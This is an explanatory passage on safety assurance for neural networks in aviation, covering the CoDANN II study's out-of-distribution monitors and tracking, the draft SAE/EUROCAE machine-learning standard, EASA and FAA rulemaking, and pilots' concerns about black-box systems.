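Between July 2020 and May 2021, EASA and Daedalean studied a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as a condition for any promise about the network's performance. Engineers measure how often the network fails on test images and argue that it will do about as well on new ones. This argument is valid only if the new images come from the same distribution as the test images, so a monitor has to check this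 in flight.

Invented figures show what the check contributes. Suppose the network overlooks an aircraft in 1 per cent of familiar images and in half of unfamiliar ones, and one image in 50 is unfamiliar. It then fails on

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%

of all images, almost twice the promised rate. If a monitor removes nine out of ten unfamiliar images, the undetected failures fall to 1.08 per cent of all images. The monitor has restored most of the promise, but like any OOD monitor it does nothing about the familiar images on which the network fails.

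The system needs other components to handle the remaining errors, so Cima and colleagues combine the network with filtering and tracking, in which a conventional program follows each detected aircraft from image to image. If the network misses an aircraft in one image, the tracker can carry the aircraft's expected position forward to the next. This fills short gaps but does not help with an aircraft that the network never detects. The study also considers how to divide the assurance levels between the network and the other components, which depends on how much of the hazard each controls.

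### Standards in December 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE write technical standards for aviation. Their joint standard on machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) is still a draft. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee at that point aimed to publish in June 2026. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's web page, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. Supporting information and worked examples are due by the end of June 2027.

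The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers learned components only up to level C. This fits run-time assurance, in which a level A monitor guards a level C network. The draft gives no method for learned components at level A, so a level A monitor would have to be conventional software unless another standard covers learned ones. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, but that higher levels need new methods.

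The first issue also excludes networks that keep learning in operation, such as those on NASA's F-15, and networks trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one planned for the "Have Leash" wingman. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue. The draft treats a learned model and the data processing it needs as one unit for assurance. If that unit includes the program that prepares the images, a level A monitor should take its data from outside the unit.

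EASA's rules are at a similar stage. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends them to cover the areas of aviation named in the act first, in a form that could be extended to others later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists only the first. The comment period for Proposed Issue 03 ended on 12 August 2026.

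The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. In it, the agency distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours introducing AI in small steps. Christensen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe the guidance from both the FAA and EASA as initial.

Pilots' representatives want more than a monitor can provide. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A black-box monitor can record a network's inputs and outputs and stop a dangerous command, but it cannot explain why the network issued that command. An investigator could learn from the recording that the network had placed the runway 180 metres too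 close and that the monitor had accepted the result, but not why the network was wrong.
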